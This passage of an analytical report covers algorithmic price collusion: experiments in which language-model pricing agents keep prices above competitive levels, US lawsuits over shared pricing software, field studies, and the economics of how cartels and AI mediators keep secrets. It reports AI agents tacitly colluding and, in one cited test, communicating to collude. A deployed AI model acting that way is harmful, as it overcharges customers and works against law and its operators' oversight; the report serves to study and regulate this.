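In most of these experiments, the same model ran every firm, with the same instructions and data. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when firms differ. Theory suggests that an impatient firm has more reason to undercut its rivals because it cares less about future retaliation, and that a firm with poor data on its rivals can't tell when to retaliate. The researchers tested both differences with agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. They made agents more or less patient by telling them to maximise profit over a longer or shorter horizon.

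| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data, one with less | 7% |
| Patient agent against a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Patient agent against a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
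| Five patient agents | 3% |
| Larger and smaller version of the model, both patient | 21% |

The results for patience and data match the theory. A difference in model size barely changed the final price, although prices took longer to settle. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it, so the size difference gave the two firms useful roles as leader and follower.

The result for three agents looks odd because, in theory, each extra firm makes collusion harder. Part of the explanation may be that the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices is wider with three firms. In the market that Calvano and colleagues designed, the monopoly price is about 31% above the competitive price with two firms and about 46% above it with three, because a third firm makes competition fiercer and gives a monopolist one more product to sell. A 36% increase with three firms could therefore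 be no closer to the monopoly price than a 22% increase with two. The three agents also took longer to coordinate.

Keppo and colleagues and Fish and colleagues disagree about how patience affects prices. Fish and colleagues rewrote the undercutting prompt to say that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later", and the average price stayed at 1.69. The new instruction was vague and still asked for profits over many periods, whereas Keppo and colleagues gave their agents a definite horizon. The two studies also used different models. The agents with the rewritten prompt wrote about avoiding price wars more often than before, and Fish and colleagues speculate that any mention of the future, even one that plays it down, makes a model think about it more. If so, a company can't make a pricing agent short-sighted merely by adding a sentence that tells it to prefer earlier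 profits.

Results also conflict on whether having more firms brings prices down. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, prices with five sellers were almost competitive. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), GPT-4 ran the firms in markets of five and six, and prices stayed above the competitive level because the leading firms held back their output. When the experimenters switched all the firms to producing whatever was most profitable given the others' current output, the market came within 1% of the competitive outcome in six rounds, so that outcome was easy to reach but the agents had stayed away from it. One likely reason for the different result is that these firms chose how much to produce and let the market set the price. A firm that produces a little more in such a market takes only a little business from the others, so cheating is less tempting than when a small price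 cut can win many customers at once.

### Models from different companies

Competing firms will often buy their pricing software from different vendors. Lee tested 11 combinations of models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek in a simulated market of four firms, with 20 runs of 200 periods for each combination. The models received a shortened form of the profit prompt.

When all four firms used the same model, Claude markets captured 79% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, Gemini markets 72%, DeepSeek markets 24% and GPT markets none. The GPT markets captured none because prices drifted above the monopoly level and the firms lost too many customers. Lee used each vendor's cheapest model with reasoning set to the minimum, which for OpenAI was GPT-5 nano. The much larger GPT-5.2 did earn profits above the competitive level in the two-firm market, so Lee's figures are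 not a reliable ranking of the AI companies.

On average, mixing models did not reduce collusion. Markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, tended to be more collusive than single-model markets using the same models. Markets that included Claude, which opened lower and cut its prices when rivals did, tended to be less collusive. Only the market with one firm using each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Having two GPT firms out of four was enough to keep prices from settling. Lee also cites an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of firms using models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs using the same model.

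This makes variety among pricing agents a less dependable protection than Keppo and colleagues' results might suggest. They found that a language model and a Q-learning program, which work in completely different ways, could not sustain high prices together. But two language models from rival companies were trained on many of the same books and websites, and may have learned similar assumptions about how a sensible business behaves.

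In Lee's mixed markets, DeepSeek firms earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini did the most to raise prices but earned the least of the three models that colluded, because the others charged a few cents less and took its customers. Once prices had stabilized, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. Economists have long described markets in which a price leader loses sales and its followers benefit. The simple repeated-game model doesn't fit these markets well, because it makes the high price depend on reliable punishment. Here the followers seem to have settled for prices just below the leader's, even though a deep cut could have earned them much more. A firm that drops to 1.50 while its three rivals charge the monopoly price of 2.05 increases its profit for that period from 0.20 to 0.34.

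### What the agent sees and how it sets prices

Some of the disagreement between experiments comes from how researchers connect a model to the market. Bichler and colleagues studied markets with identical products, where competition is harsher because the cheapest seller gets every customer. They first paired seven standard learning programs with one another and with themselves, in 28 combinations. After ten million periods, prices were in the competitive range in 25 of them. The seven programs did not include Q-learning, which produced high prices in the earlier experiment in a market with differentiated products, so the two results are compatible. Together they suggest that particular learning methods lead to prices above the competitive level in particular markets, but that algorithms in general do not.

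Language models could keep prices high even when the products were identical, but only under some arrangements. In one, which Fish and colleagues also used, each model saw the full record of past prices, including its rival's, and chose one price per period. Two of these agents kept prices high. In another, each model saw only a summary of its own results and chose probabilities for different prices, which ordinary software then used to draw prices for the next 25 periods. Two of these agents moved towards the competitive price.

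Bichler and colleagues think a raw price history makes a shared high price easy to notice and keep to. An agent with a summary does something closer to a search: it tries a high price, loses the sale, and shifts its probabilities towards lower prices. Given the repeated-game condition, hiding rivals' prices should also make collusion harder. But the two arrangements differ in several ways, so we can't separate the effect of hiding prices from the effects of the other changes using this comparison. Calling a language model for every price is expensive, so sellers of cheap goods may choose the second arrangement to save money.

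When the researchers mixed the two types, some markets never settled on a price. One agent would post a high price, and the other would learn to profit by charging less. Occasionally the first agent cut its price to win back customers, then raised it again. Both agents' prices stayed above cost for long stretches. An investigator looking for steady, matching prices could miss this pattern, even though customers were paying too much throughout.

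### From two simulated sellers to a real market

In laboratory studies, pricing agents kept prices high even when demand varied or the firms differed. With Q-learning, random swings in demand reduced the profit measure from 85% to 80%, and larger swings reduced it to 70%. When one firm's costs were half the other's, the measure was still 76%. Fish and colleagues also found prices above the competitive level when demand was noisy and when one firm had the better product.

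Real markets differ from these simulations in larger ways. Most of the experiments have a fixed set of sellers with one product each, and a formula that stands in for the buyers. A real cement maker faces new competitors, big customers who bargain, and managers who override the software. Most of these should make tacit collusion harder. But collusion could also be easier in real markets, because agents there may be able to communicate, which the experimenters deliberately prevented. Fish and colleagues point to a test by the company Andon Labs in which language models that were able to communicate did so to collude.

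Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu are among the companies starting to use generative AI pricing tools, according to Fish and colleagues. This doesn't mean their prices are collusive, and finding out whether they are requires evidence from actual markets, such as the field data and court cases in the next section.

The agreement between experiments is also weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests. Fish and colleagues, Garra, Lee, and Lee and Park tested many models, but all in versions of the market that Calvano and colleagues designed, usually with the same costs and demand. Newer models may also have been trained on text about the experiments. Fish and colleagues raise the possibility that public documents about antitrust, including their own paper, could teach future models to price less competitively.

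The experiments also don't show how firms would respond to their agents' results. A company can compare its profits with a competitor's and change its agent. When Fish and colleagues gave one firm the profit prompt and the other the undercutting prompt, both charged prices above the competitive level, but the firm with the undercutting prompt earned more. In Lee's markets, the followers earned more than the leader. If managers copy whichever rival is doing best, they may gradually replace the agents that keep prices high, and prices could fall. But they might instead notice that the whole industry earns more when nobody undercuts, and keep the agents they have.

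## When does shared pricing software become price-fixing?

In the experiments, each pricing agent worked for a single firm. Real hotels, landlords and restaurants often get pricing software from a company that also serves their competitors. If that vendor sees every rival's bookings and recommends a price to each, the rivals may all end up charging cartel prices without speaking to one another.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American lawyers call price-fixing through shared software a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which the vendor is the hub, the competitors are the spokes, and an agreement among the competitors is the rim. If there is such an agreement, courts treat the arrangement as price-fixing, which is illegal whatever its benefits. If each competitor only has its own contract with the vendor, courts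 normally apply the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits and under which plaintiffs rarely win.

### How a vendor can raise prices

Suppose two hotels use pricing software from the same vendor. The software continuously sends the vendor each hotel's prices and bookings. The vendor's program estimates demand and returns a recommended price, which goes straight into the hotel's booking system unless a manager changes it. The price guests pay then depends largely on whose profit the program is designed to maximise.

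Suppose a hotel fills 120 − p + r/2 rooms when it charges p dollars and its rival charges r, and an extra guest costs it nothing. If each hotel maximises its own profit, each charges $80, fills 80 rooms and earns $6,400 a night. If the program maximises their combined profit, it recommends $120 to both, and each hotel fills only 60 rooms but earns $7,200.

A hotel could do better still by ignoring the advice. If it charges $90 while its rival stays at $120, it fills 90 rooms and earns $8,100, and the rival's profit drops to $5,400. So each hotel needs a reason to expect the other to follow the recommendations. The vendor can provide that reason by making the recommendations awkward to override, by telling clients how often others comply, or by quickly lowering the rival's price when one hotel deviates.

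A vendor pools data when it uses one client's private information to calculate another client's price. Without pooling, each hotel gets advice based on its own records and perhaps on public prices, much as if it had hired its own analyst. In this example, the recommended price depends on whether the program maximises each hotel's own profit or the hotels' joint profit. It would recommend $80 in the first case even with pooled data, and could recommend $120 in the second using only public prices. But pooling helps the vendor estimate the most profitable joint price and spot private discounts. A firm has little reason to let its rivals benefit from its private data unless it expects something in return, so courts treat pooling as evidence of an agreement.

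### Two lawsuits over the same software

Two federal appeals courts have ruled on Rainmaker, a hotel-pricing program that the software company Cendyn acquired in 2019. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests alleged that Las Vegas casino-hotels used Rainmaker to inflate room prices. A Nevada judge dismissed the case in 2024 because the guests had not plausibly alleged even a tacit agreement among the hotels. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal in August 2025.

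By then the guests had dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another, and argued instead that the hotels' separate contracts with Cendyn, taken together, restrained trade. The judges rejected this because each hotel had chosen the software independently and could refuse its advice. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the guests alleged only that the software might use a hotel's own confidential data to advise that hotel. The court noted that its analysis might have been different if they had alleged that the software pooled confidential data from different hotels.

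The guests asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling (No. 25-1109), but it declined on 20 April 2026 (Arcieri, 2026, *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels*). The refusal leaves the lower court's ruling in place without endorsing it.

Three months later, on 29 July, the Third Circuit revived a similar suit against Cendyn and a group of Atlantic City casino-hotels in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026). The guests in this case alleged that every hotel continuously fed its current, private prices and occupancy figures into Rainmaker, and that the program used all of this data to recommend rates to each hotel. They also alleged that each hotel knew the others were doing the same, and that the hotels accepted 90% of the recommendations. According to the guests, hotels needed special permission to override a recommendation, reserved for "need and extreme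 circumstances", and Cendyn scored each hotel on how often it overrode them.

An appeals court reviewing a dismissal has to assume the allegations are true. The judges stressed that they drew no conclusions about how the software actually works. Nobody has yet proved that Cendyn pooled the hotels' data.

The guests also alleged that the hotels' combined occupancy fell by 8% between 2017 and 2019 while their room revenue rose by about 22%. They said that in 2022 the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. Higher prices and emptier hotels are what we would expect from the two-hotel example if the software maximised combined profit. But US consumer prices rose by about 14% between 2019 and 2022, so inflation accounted for part of the 25% price increase. Hard Rock, which opened in 2018, was an exception because its occupancy mostly rose.

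The Third Circuit accepted that high prices among a few firms can result from tacit collusion alone. But it thought casino-hotels had an unusually strong reason to cut their rates, because a guest in a cheap room may spend money gambling. If each guest brings in $30 of gambling profit, the competitive price in the two-hotel example falls from $80 to $60. The judges could think of no explanation other than collusion for the hotels' failure to compete for guests.

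That seems too strong. According to annual reports that the court itself cited, gambling fell from about 72% of the industry's revenue in 2017 to about 55% in 2019, while rooms rose from 11% to 19%. A hotel that earns a larger share of its revenue from rooms has less reason to sell them cheaply, although higher room prices could also have caused the larger share.

The hotels replied that a conspiracy was unlikely because they had adopted the software at different times over 14 years. The court answered that the alleged conspiracy lay in how they used the software from 2018 onwards, not in the decision to buy it. The hotels also pointed out that they kept the final say over prices. But under US law, competitors who agree on a price have fixed it even if they don't always charge it, and the judges thought that accepting 90% of the software's recommendations supported an inference that the hotels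 had agreed. That acceptance rate is weak evidence by itself, since a hotel might follow an honest adviser just as often if the advice was good. The alleged obstacles to overriding the recommendations are stronger evidence, because an adviser working only for the hotel would have less reason to create them.

The International Center for Law & Economics, which supported the hotels, asked whether petrol stations that put the same pricing formula into Excel would also be breaking the law. The court said Excel was different because a spreadsheet doesn't collect private data from every station and use it to advise the others. It borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Under that test, if a man named Bob isn't allowed to collect confidential pricing strategies from everyone in a market and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm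 probably isn't either.

Lawyers disagree about how much the two appeals courts differ. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, see a potential conflict that the Supreme Court might have to resolve. Mondaq's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) attributes the different outcomes to the facts alleged, not to the legal standard. The second reading fits the Ninth Circuit's remark about pooling. It also fits other cases. In July 2025, for example, a court dismissed a case against national hotel chains that used IDeaS software. Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that the hotel cases dismissed up to then lacked allegations that the software used competitors' confidential data. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes an emerging consensus that a claim of agreement among competitors can go ahead if and only if the plaintiffs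 allege pooling.

Courts may still disagree about how much detail a complaint needs to allege that pricing software pooled competitors' data. The trial judge in New Jersey found no claim in the Atlantic City complaint that Cendyn pooled or mixed the hotels' data. The appeals judges found that claim in the same document, and said that plaintiffs shouldn't have to explain how secret software works before they have had a chance to inspect it. This matters to hotel guests because they see only the price. The Third Circuit has since refused to reconsider its decision, as Santoni (2026) reported in *Casinos Lose Bid For 3rd Circ. Redo In Room-Pricing Suit*, and the guests will now need evidence to support their claim.

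### Settlements and criminal cases

In the best-known dispute over pricing software, the US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords, in August 2024. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private data on their leases, and that its software used the data to push rents up. RealPage denied this.

In November 2025 the department announced a proposed settlement under which RealPage would stop using competitors' private data when calculating rents. It could still train its models on private data at least 12 months old, but the models could not estimate effects for any area smaller than a state. It would also have to remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices, and accept a court-appointed monitor. The settlement included no fine and no admission of wrongdoing. RealPage's lawyer said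 that its past use of anonymised private data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

The data limits address the vendor's ability to see rivals' current prices, and the rule on features addresses pressure to follow its advice. RealPage could still use public rents to advise many competing landlords. In a separate class action by tenants, Greystar, the largest apartment manager in the United States, agreed to pay $50 million, and 25 other companies agreed to pay more than $90 million between them.

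A company can act as a hub without using AI. In 2023 the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, which collected prices, costs and output from competing meat processors and sold detailed reports back to them. According to the complaint, Agri Stats' clients accounted for more than 90% of US broiler chicken sales. The department alleged that the reports helped processors raise prices and restrict supply, while Agri Stats said they helped producers become more efficient. The two sides settled in May 2026.

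Price-fixing can also be a crime in the United States, punishable by up to ten years in prison for individuals. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty to agreeing on prices with other sellers and writing software to carry out the agreement. The Justice Department said it would not tolerate collusion, whether in a smoke-filled room or through pricing algorithms. The Topkins case was relatively simple because the sellers had agreed before anyone wrote the code. A case like the Atlantic City one would be much harder, because prosecutors would have to prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt, probably without any conversation between the hotels as evidence.

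### Laws aimed at the software

Since agreements are hard to prove, some legislatures have tried to regulate the software directly. New York was the first state to do this for rents. Its law prohibits companies from providing landlords with software that performs a "coordinating function", such as combining price information from several landlords to recommend rents (Morgan Lewis, *New York Bans Algorithmic Rent-Setting Tools, Signaling Heightened State Antitrust Enforcement*, 2025). It also prohibits landlords from knowingly or recklessly using such recommendations to set rents.

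RealPage's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) argues that the law restricts free speech and asks the court to block it temporarily. New York Attorney General Letitia James replied that pricing algorithms can let landlords charge far more than a competitive market would allow (Multifamily Dive, 2026).

On 29 September 2026 Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked the state from enforcing the provision aimed at landlords. She held that a recommended rent is commercial speech even when software produces it, so a law restricting it must reasonably fit its purpose. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York's Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026), she thought this provision probably didn't, because it made no distinction between public and private data. A landlord could have broken the law by hiring a consultant who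 ran the neighbourhood's advertised rents through a program and suggested a price.

Caproni called the decision a "close call" (Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test For Personalized Pricing Laws*, 2026) and found RealPage only "marginally" likely to win (Eslinger, *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*, 2026). She left the rule for software providers in force, and tenants can still sue. The attorney general asked her on 14 October to reconsider, and RealPage opposed the request (Monterose, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*, 2026).

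A law limited to private data would probably have a better chance in court, but it would not cover every way software can keep prices high. In laboratory experiments, language models kept prices high when their only information about rivals was the prices those rivals charged.

California took a different approach with AB 325, in force since January 2026. The law covers any method used by two or more people that draws on competitors' data, public or private, to influence prices. But using or distributing such a tool is illegal only as part of a conspiracy, or if someone coerces another person into adopting the recommended price. AB 325 also makes it easier to sue, because plaintiffs don't have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. New Jersey's law on rents, which takes effect in July 2027, will prohibit landlords from paying a "coordinator" for its services and coordinators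 from facilitating agreements or parallel pricing.

### Can restaurants under one brand fix prices?

Two proposed class actions filed in October 2026 test the theory on McDonald's, whose US restaurants are about 95% franchised. The first, by Illinois customer Michael Thomas, alleges that the company's AI pricing tool draws on private data, such as each restaurant's sales, that competing franchisees wouldn't normally share. It also alleges that average menu prices rose by roughly 40% over five years (Bott, 2026, *McDonald's Accused Of Using AI To Hike Menu Prices*). The second suit makes similar claims and also names the consulting firm Deloitte, which allegedly ran the part of the system that franchisees use.

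McDonald's told Reuters, in *McDonald's hit with class action alleging AI-powered menu price-fixing* (2026), that the allegations were speculative and uninformed. It says the tool is optional and franchisees set their own prices. There is some evidence that franchisees don't always follow the company's proposals. In August McDonald's chief executive said that only 60% of US restaurants were offering its proposed menu of ten items for under $3, according to ETV Bharat's *McDonald's Sued Over AI Tool That Recommends Prices To US Franchisees* (2026).

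Casino-hotels compete with one another, but a court will have to decide whether restaurants in the same chain do. National Law Review's *When Does a Burger Chain's Pricing Tool Become Price Fixing?* (2026) describes precedents on both sides. An appeals court held in 2022 that Burger King and its franchisees were separate enough to be capable of conspiring. McDonald's told the FTC in 2023 that it gives franchisees no exclusive territories because competition from nearby restaurants encourages quality. But the Supreme Court lets companies place some restrictions on the dealers who sell their products, judging them by their overall effect on competition.

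The company's incentives are mixed too. McDonald's collects a percentage of each restaurant's sales, so it loses money if two neighbouring franchisees undercut each other and their combined sales fall. That gives it a reason to recommend higher prices. But the franchisees pay for ingredients and wages, so McDonald's may prefer lower prices and more customers than the franchisees would. A 40% rise in menu prices doesn't by itself show whether the tool pushed them up or down, since food and labour costs rose as well.

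### What happened to prices in real markets

A building manager who checks rents twice a year will often charge too much or too little. Software that reacts within days can cut rents when apartments stand empty and raise them when demand is strong. This can benefit tenants as well as landlords, because fewer apartments stay empty at rents that are too high.

Calder-Wang and Kim found evidence of coordination among landlords using pricing software in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, a study of US apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019. They identified which management companies had adopted the software and compared their buildings with others in the same market. The buildings with software raised rents more in booms and lowered them more in downturns. But the study also found higher rents where more landlords used the software. A model in which users of the software maximised their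 combined profit fitted the data better than one in which each maximised its own. Calder-Wang and Kim estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of an affected apartment.

In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated a higher cost of $70 a month for tenants in buildings that used the software, or a total of $3.8 billion in 2023. Both figures depend heavily on assumptions about what rents would have been without coordination, which nobody can observe.

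Better forecasts can even undermine collusion. The Third Circuit cites research by Miklós-Thal and Tucker showing that when firms can predict periods of high demand, they are more tempted to undercut one another in those periods. For example, if two sellers of identical products have a discount factor of 0.6, all their future profits together are worth 1.5 times an average period's profit today. A seller that undercuts gains the other's half of this period's profit but loses its own half of all future profits. In an average period, it would gain 0.5 times an average period's profit and lose 0.75, so it keeps its price high. If its software predicts that this period will be twice as profitable as usual, it would gain 1 and still lose 0.75, so it cuts its price.

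The clearest field evidence of harm comes from German petrol stations, which have to report every price change to a public authority. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2020), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened after pricing software became widely available there in 2017. They didn't know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in pricing, such as much faster reactions to rivals. Adoption raised profit margins by about 9% at stations with competitors nearby, but not at stations without any. If the software had only helped stations find their most profitable price, margins should have risen at isolated stations too.

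In markets with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. Pump prices rose by a smaller percentage, because most of the price is tax and the cost of fuel. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, for instance, a 28% rise adds just over 2 cents. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which suggests that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other.

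The petrol study doesn't show that any vendor pooled private data or that the station owners agreed on anything. If the programs separately learned to keep prices high, drivers paid more without any agreement among the owners. That kind of pricing is probably legal in the US.

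## Could AI help cartels and criminal groups trust one another and stay hidden?

The German petrol stations may have kept their margins high without any agreement, in which case their owners had nothing to hide. An explicit cartel can do more, such as dividing up customers or choosing who wins each contract, but its members have problems that lawful partners don't. Each can gain by secretly selling below the agreed price. The others can't sue a member who cheats, because courts don't enforce agreements to break the law. Any member can also report the cartel to the authorities.

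In 1995, an informer ended the best-known cartel of the decade, among makers of lysine, an amino acid used in animal feed. The informer, Mark Whitacre, was an executive at Archer Daniels Midland who cooperated with the FBI. Until then, authorities had mostly assumed that international cartels were beyond their reach.

### How long do cartels last?

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed many studies and found that cartels last about five years on average, though many collapse within a year and many others last far longer. Connor (2011) gives a median of 57 months and a mean of 82 months, which is higher because a minority of cartels are very durable. Zhou's *Evaluating Leniency* cites an average of eight years for international cartels of the 1990s.

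In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow (2010) examined 81 international cartels convicted in the United States or the European Union since 1990 to find out what keeps a cartel going. A third had a scheme for compensating members whose sales fell short of their agreed share, and these were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that relied on a trade association were also less likely to collapse on their own. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse. A cartel that has to retaliate is usually in trouble already, though in theory the threat of retaliation may hold prices up. A member close to bankruptcy also put the cartel at risk, because it needed money at once and had little future profit to lose.

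All these figures come from cartels that the authorities caught. Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?*, show that discovered cartels are a fair sample of all cartels if every cartel faces the same yearly risks of collapse and discovery. If those risks differ between cartels, the sample can be biased. Suppose half of cartels have a 50% chance of collapsing each year and the other half a 5% chance, and the authorities find 10% of the survivors each year but never find a cartel that has already collapsed. The average cartel lasts 4.4 years, but the average discovered cartel lasts 6.3, because the authorities have more chances to find the stable ones. If cartels differ mainly in how easy they are to find, discovered cartels are instead shorter-lived than the average cartel, because the easily found ones are caught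 sooner.

Harrington and Wei estimate that the actual bias is modest, and that a cartel has about a 17% chance each year of collapsing, being discovered or both, which implies an average life of roughly six years. They also point out that many writers, Harrington among them, misread the yearly risk of around 15% from earlier studies as the chance of getting caught. That figure is the chance that a cartel ends for any reason, so the chance of getting caught could be much lower.

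Researchers also cannot work out from such data how many cartels are never discovered. *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* collects published opinions on the question, and most are that authorities uncover between 10% and 33% of cartels. If AI tools helped some cartels avoid discovery for good, those cartels would be missing from the records, and the average duration in the records might not change.

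### Rewarding the first to confess

Leniency programmes reduce or cancel the penalty for the first member of a cartel to confess. Suppose a company expects another $6 million in profit from its cartel and a 10% chance of a $10 million fine. Confessing would save it an expected $1 million but cost it $6 million, so it stays silent. If the cartel is about to collapse, the company no longer expects that profit, so confessing costs it nothing. The other members can make the same calculation, and only the first to confess gets the full benefit, so each has a reason to confess before the others.

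Harrington and Wei cite a model in which members of every dying cartel race to confess if the first to do so escapes all penalties. A healthy cartel is much harder to break with such leniency. A tool that only prevented quarrels, for instance by working out fair compensation when one member's sales fell short, would therefore also protect a cartel from leniency.

It is hard to measure how well these programmes work. An effective programme can at first raise the average age of discovered cartels, because the least stable cartels disband at once and leave the durable ones to be found. The average falls only later, as the programme deters cartels or breaks them up sooner. Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels became significantly more likely to end after 1995, but authorities were also stepping up enforcement against international cartels in other ways at the time, so the change can't be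 attributed to leniency alone.

### The arithmetic of keeping a secret

If each of n members informs with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that nobody informs is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If each person has a 5% chance of leaking the secret, five people would keep it about 77% of the time and fifty people about 8% of the time. If the 5% is a yearly risk, five people have only a 28% chance of keeping the secret for five years (0.95²⁵).

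In practice, members of a group share circumstances, so their decisions to inform aren't independent. Suppose half of all groups operate in calm conditions, where nobody informs, and the other half come under pressure that gives each member a 10% chance of informing. The average chance is still 5%, but a group of fifty now keeps its secret about half the time instead of 8%, because the calm groups never leak. So for a given average risk, shared circumstances make a large conspiracy safer than the formula implies. Leniency has the opposite effect, because the fear that somebody else will confess first raises every member's chance of informing at once.

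The formula also treats all members as equally loyal and well informed, but an organiser can recruit relatives and tell most members very little. And p may rise with n, because a member of a larger group usually gets a smaller share of the proceeds and so has less to lose by ending the scheme.

AI could probably reduce the number of people who know a secret more easily than it could make each person less likely to reveal it. If software did the work of 45 of the 50 people, the chance of keeping the secret would rise from 8% to 77%. But the software, or the company that provides it, could also leak. If its records exposed the group 20% of the time, the chance would fall to 62%. Prosecutors can offer a human bookkeeper a lighter sentence in exchange for testimony, which they can't do with a program. However, investigators who obtain the program's records don't need anybody to testify about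 what was said.

### Why a cartel might hide information from itself

Several real cartels kept members' individual sales figures hidden from one another, even though sharing them could have helped reveal cheating. At meetings in Italy, makers of isostatic graphite, a material used in electrodes and semiconductors, passed round a calculator. Each company secretly entered its own sales, so everyone saw the total and could work out their own market share but nobody else's. The European copper plumbing tube cartel at first circulated each company's figures, then switched to a statistical bureau that sent back only totals. These companies were already breaking the law, so legal caution doesn't easily explain why they hid the figures from one another.

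Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, offer an explanation for why cartel members might keep information from one another. Information helps a cartel catch cheats and set the most profitable price, but it also helps a would-be cheat choose the right moment. The help to cheats outweighs the benefits when members have divided the market into home territories. Each company can easily tell when a rival sells in its territory, and it doesn't need to know about demand elsewhere to set its own price. Details about other territories are useful mainly to a company thinking of selling there.

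Suppose a French member could steal the German member's biggest customer. The German company charges that customer $10 million in a good year and $6 million in a bad one. Good and bad years are equally likely, and we can ignore costs. If the French company doesn't know what kind of year it is, it can offer just under $6 million and win for certain, or just under $10 million and win half the time, so the best it can expect is about $6 million. If it does know, it can wait for a good year and take almost $10 million. If cheating would cost it $7 million in future profits, it will gain from cheating, and the cartel will collapse, only if it can tell good years from bad.

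Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that, under their assumptions, companies must be more patient to sustain this kind of cartel when they have better information about rivals. The result depends heavily on those assumptions. If companies can't reliably detect an invasion, some openness helps, and the two economists have shown elsewhere that full openness is best for cartels in certain standard models of competition. The historical evidence is also thin. Of four cartels that clearly hid members' figures from one another, three had divided up territories or customers, compared with 10 of 20 other cartels, a difference that is not statistically significant. The companies may also have hidden figures for a simpler reason, since people are more willing to report honestly if their rivals won't see the numbers.

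MIT News reports that companies accused of price-fixing can argue that they shared too little data to have colluded. If some cartels work better when they share less, as the theory implies, that legal defence is weaker.

### What a mediator adds

A mediator can hide a plan, as well as data, from the members. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe a company that must sometimes charge a low price to keep a rival out of its market, but will do so only if it can charge a high price in the next period. If the rival knows when the high price is coming, it will enter then. A mediator can tell the company to alternate between the two prices without telling the rival when each one is coming. The rival then never thinks a high price is more than 50% likely, so it stays out.

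The result is ingenious, but the proof only covers cases where a dollar of next period's profit is worth between 14.8 and 14.9 cents today. Real companies are rarely so impatient. The economists chose this tiny range to keep the proof simple and say that a more complicated scheme would widen it. In one variation, where one company has a much larger home market, the result holds when the other company values next period's dollar at about 95 cents.

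Members who hide things from one another may still need to communicate. Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, study players who meet repeatedly but see only imperfect, private signs of what the others have done. Without communication, their results are limited to what would be nearly stable in a single encounter, and the exact limit depends on how patient they are and how good the signs are. Under certain conditions, free and unverified messages can bring them close to the best joint result.

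Cartels need both secrecy and communication, and a mediator that hears from each member privately can provide both. Cartels have long hired people to do this. In the plasterboard cartel, an independent consultant collected each producer's figure in confidence and sent back the total. Industry groups and accounting firms audited the members of several cartels, including those in vitamins and citric acid, to check that they reported their sales truthfully. The Swiss consulting firm AC-Treuhand assisted three cartels among European chemical companies.

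An AI mediator would therefore do more cheaply what consultants already do for cartels. It could matter most to small cartels that can't afford a consultant or can't find one willing to take the risk.

### A secret bid in Kumatori

The best evidence that secrecy among members can help a cartel comes from a Japanese town. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2021) uses court records to study building contractors in Kumatori who took turns winning the town's contracts. In each auction, the contractor whose turn it was had to bid lowest, and the others had to lose on purpose.

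On small contracts, the losers had little reason to cheat. Then in 2006 the town auctioned a housing complex about 17.5 times the size of the projects these firms usually bid on. The ring told the designated losers what to bid but not what the winner would bid. The gap between the two lowest bids was 11.4% of the town's maximum price, compared with an average of less than 1% in other auctions. According to the court, the winner gave up that money to make its bid hard for the others to guess.

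Suppose a town will pay up to $100 million for a building, and a contractor that cheats loses future profits worth $60 million. We can again ignore costs. If everyone knows the planned winning bid, it can't be higher than $60 million, because a rival would gain by undercutting it. But if the planned winner draws its bid at random and keeps it secret, it can bid the full $100 million 60% of the time and something lower otherwise, with the odds chosen so that no rival can expect more than $60 million from cheating. For example, a rival that bids $80 million wins only 75% of the time, so it can expect $60 million. This raises the average winning bid from $60 million to about $91 million.

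Kumatori is a single case, and the unusual secrecy appears in only one auction. Hiding a bid from the other members didn't protect the ring from the police, who began investigating in 2007. A court convicted four people over the housing contract, including two officials of the contractors' association who had carried messages between the bidders.

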